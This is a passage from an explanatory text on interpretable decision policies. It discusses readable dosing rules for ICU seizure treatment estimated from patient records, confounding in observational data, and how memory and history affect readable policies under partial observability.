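These counts don't reflect what the features mean, so a test on the unnamed "feature 12" in Ms. Pac-Man counts as much as a test on the height of a ball. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its features are clearer, and that only user studies can establish which measures reflect people's understanding. Asking people to predict one action would still be a narrow test. Asking them where the agent will be ten steps later would show whether they understood its behaviour over time.

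### Treating seizures in intensive care

Medical researchers call a policy a dynamic treatment regime, a rule that adjusts treatment as the patient's condition changes. According to *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, the optimal regime is the one that would bring the greatest average benefit if the whole population followed it.

*Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Parikh, Lanners, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) estimates such rules from the records of 995 intensive-care patients with epileptiform activity, which means seizures or related abnormal patterns in their EEGs. Drugs can suppress this activity but may do harm themselves. The study covers propofol, a sedative that flows continuously into a vein, and levetiracetam, which patients receive in single doses. The outcome is the patient's level of disability, or death, at discharge.

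The method has four steps:

1. Fit a simple pharmacological model to each patient, which estimates how strongly that patient's brain activity responds to each drug.
2. Fit a dosing rule to the doses that each patient's doctors gave.
3. Group each patient with others who had similar medical histories and drug responses but received different treatment.
4. Average the dosing rules within the group, choosing the weights that give the lowest estimated risk of a bad outcome.

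The similarity in step 3 gives more weight to features that predict the outcome:

distance = Σ (importance of feature) × (difference in feature)²

Suppose severity of illness has an importance of 0.5 and age 0.1. A patient who differs by one unit in severity is at a distance of 0.5, and one who differs by two units in age is at 0.4, so the second patient is the closer match. Doctors can read these importances and inspect the matched patients.

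All the propofol rules have the same form. The dose is the sum of up to seven amounts, each of which applies only if the share of time with abnormal activity passes a threshold. The amounts below are invented:

| Condition | Amount (mg per kg per hour) |
|---|---|
| Over 25% in the last hour | 0.5 |
| Over 50% in the last hour | 0.5 |
| Over 75% in the last hour | 1.0 |
| Over 25% in the last 6 hours | 0.3 |
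| Over 50% in the last 6 hours | 0.2 |
| Over 25% in both the last hour and the last 6 hours | 0.4 |
| Over 25% in both the last 6 and the last 12 hours | 0.1 |

A patient with activity 60% of the time in the last hour, 30% in the last six and 20% in the last twelve would get 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7. The levetiracetam rule has the same conditions plus a base amount, and applies only if the patient has not had the drug in the last 12 hours.

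Averaging two rules averages their amounts, so the result has the same form. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which keeps each dose within the range that similar patients' fitted rules would give. Parikh and colleagues call the method safe partly for this reason. But the amounts differ from patient to patient, so a doctor can read any one patient's rule but can't learn a single policy that applies to all of them.

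The best rules would have lowered the risk of a bad outcome by an estimated 23.6 percentage points on average. The estimated risk fell from 17% to 6% for the least ill patients, and from 73% to 36% for those with severity scores of 30 to 34. The recommended propofol doses were generally lower than those doctors gave for mild activity, but slightly higher for severe activity in the last hour in patients with severity scores below 30. This does not fit well with the paper's summary, which recommends assertive treatment of strong activity in the more critically ill.

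In simulations, where the right answer is known, the method performed best in 17 of 32 set-ups and was among the top four in 29. Some deep reinforcement learning methods came close to it in the set-up most like the hospital data, so readability did not reduce performance there.

An earlier study, also of 995 patients, shows how clinicians can check the matching (Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022, *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients*). Three neurologists reviewed three randomly chosen groups of matched patients. They read hospital notes that the matching program had not used, looking for medical differences that would make the comparison unfair, and found no serious problem. This check could have exposed an error not visible in the rule itself, but it covered only three groups, and all three neurologists were co-authors. The study also used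 a different matching program and estimated how much harm untreated epileptiform activity does, not which doses are best.

### How past records can mislead

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a helpful drug can look harmful. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that doctors stepped up drug treatment in 67% to 81% of cases with three worrying EEG patterns, and that seizures remained common over the next 24 hours. In this invented example, a drug lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points for everyone:

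| Patients | Treated | Bad outcomes | Untreated | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Severely ill | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the drug raises the risk by 20 points. The rule "never give the drug" would be readable but wrong. Comparing patients of equal severity corrects the error, but only if the records include severity. Parikh and colleagues must assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they acknowledge that unmeasured features of the disease might violate this assumption.

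Treatment over time adds a further difficulty because doctors choose doses in response to brain activity, and the doses then change that activity. A patient may have a calm EEG because the illness is mild or because the drugs are working. The researchers therefore match patients on drug response and on features recorded before treatment, and compare whole dosing rules instead of single doses.

Records also contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely chose. Suppose a new policy always takes an action that doctors took 10% of the time. If their choices were independent, only one patient in 100,000 would have received that action five times in a row. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fitting a tree to clinicians' behaviour and recommending the actions they most often chose in each state. Such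 a policy is easier to evaluate, but it can't discover a treatment that few doctors have tried.

The estimate of 23.6 points may also be too high because the method picks the rule with the lowest estimated risk. If two rules both have a true risk of 40% and chance errors put the estimates at 35% and 45%, the method picks the first rule, whose risk then looks five points lower than it is. The reported margin of 1.9 points doesn't cover errors in the assumptions.

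The study also does not predict what would happen to a patient between the first dose and discharge. Its pharmacological models help match patients, but Parikh and colleagues do not use them to simulate untried treatments. A doctor can therefore read off the next dose and an estimated final risk, but not the expected course of the seizures. Parikh and colleagues call for clinical trials. In *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016), Zhang, Laber and colleagues write regimes as lists of if-then statements. They point out that researchers often estimate a regime to generate hypotheses, not to dictate treatment. For that purpose, a rule that experts can understand and dispute may be more useful than an opaque one.

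### When the right action depends on the past

The policies so far choose an action from the current state, but often the agent receives only an observation that leaves out part of the state. Suppose a robot passes a sign that points left or right, then drives down a plain corridor to a junction. The junction looks the same in both cases. A tree that tests only the current camera image must always turn the same way there, so it will be wrong half the time if both signs are equally common.

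Distillation doesn't solve this. A neural teacher with a memory would turn correctly, but its recorded actions at the junction would be half "left" and half "right", and no test on the current image could separate them. The resulting tree would be short and clear, but it would omit the sign that determined the teacher's choice.

One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. SCoBots include each object's previous position, and the seizure rule uses averages over 1, 6 and 12 hours. A second patient's EEG might also show activity for 60% of the last hour, but none before that. The six-hour average would be 10%, so with the invented amounts this patient would get a dose of 1.0 instead of 1.7. A rule that tested only the last hour would give both patients the same dose.

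Designers have to decide in advance which parts of the past matter. The levetiracetam rule checks whether the patient has received the drug in the last 12 hours. The study takes the drug's half-life to be 8 hours, so a patient who received a dose 13 hours ago still has about a third of it in the body, but the rule treats this patient like one who has never had the drug. Longer histories would help but would make the policy harder to read. For example, ten past readings of cart-pole's four numbers would give a tree 40 features to choose from.

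A recurrent neural network, which Saulières lists among the usual tools for partly hidden states, learns what to remember. It carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. These numbers have no names, so a tree that tested them would be as hard to read as the one for Ms. Pac-Man. Adding one test of a named memory, such as "the last sign pointed left", would make the robot's policy readable again.

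Memory can't recover a fact that never appeared in the observations. A doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks worse in a way nobody records. A rule learned from the records cannot respond to that sign, and if the sign also predicts the outcome, the estimate of the rule's benefit will be wrong.
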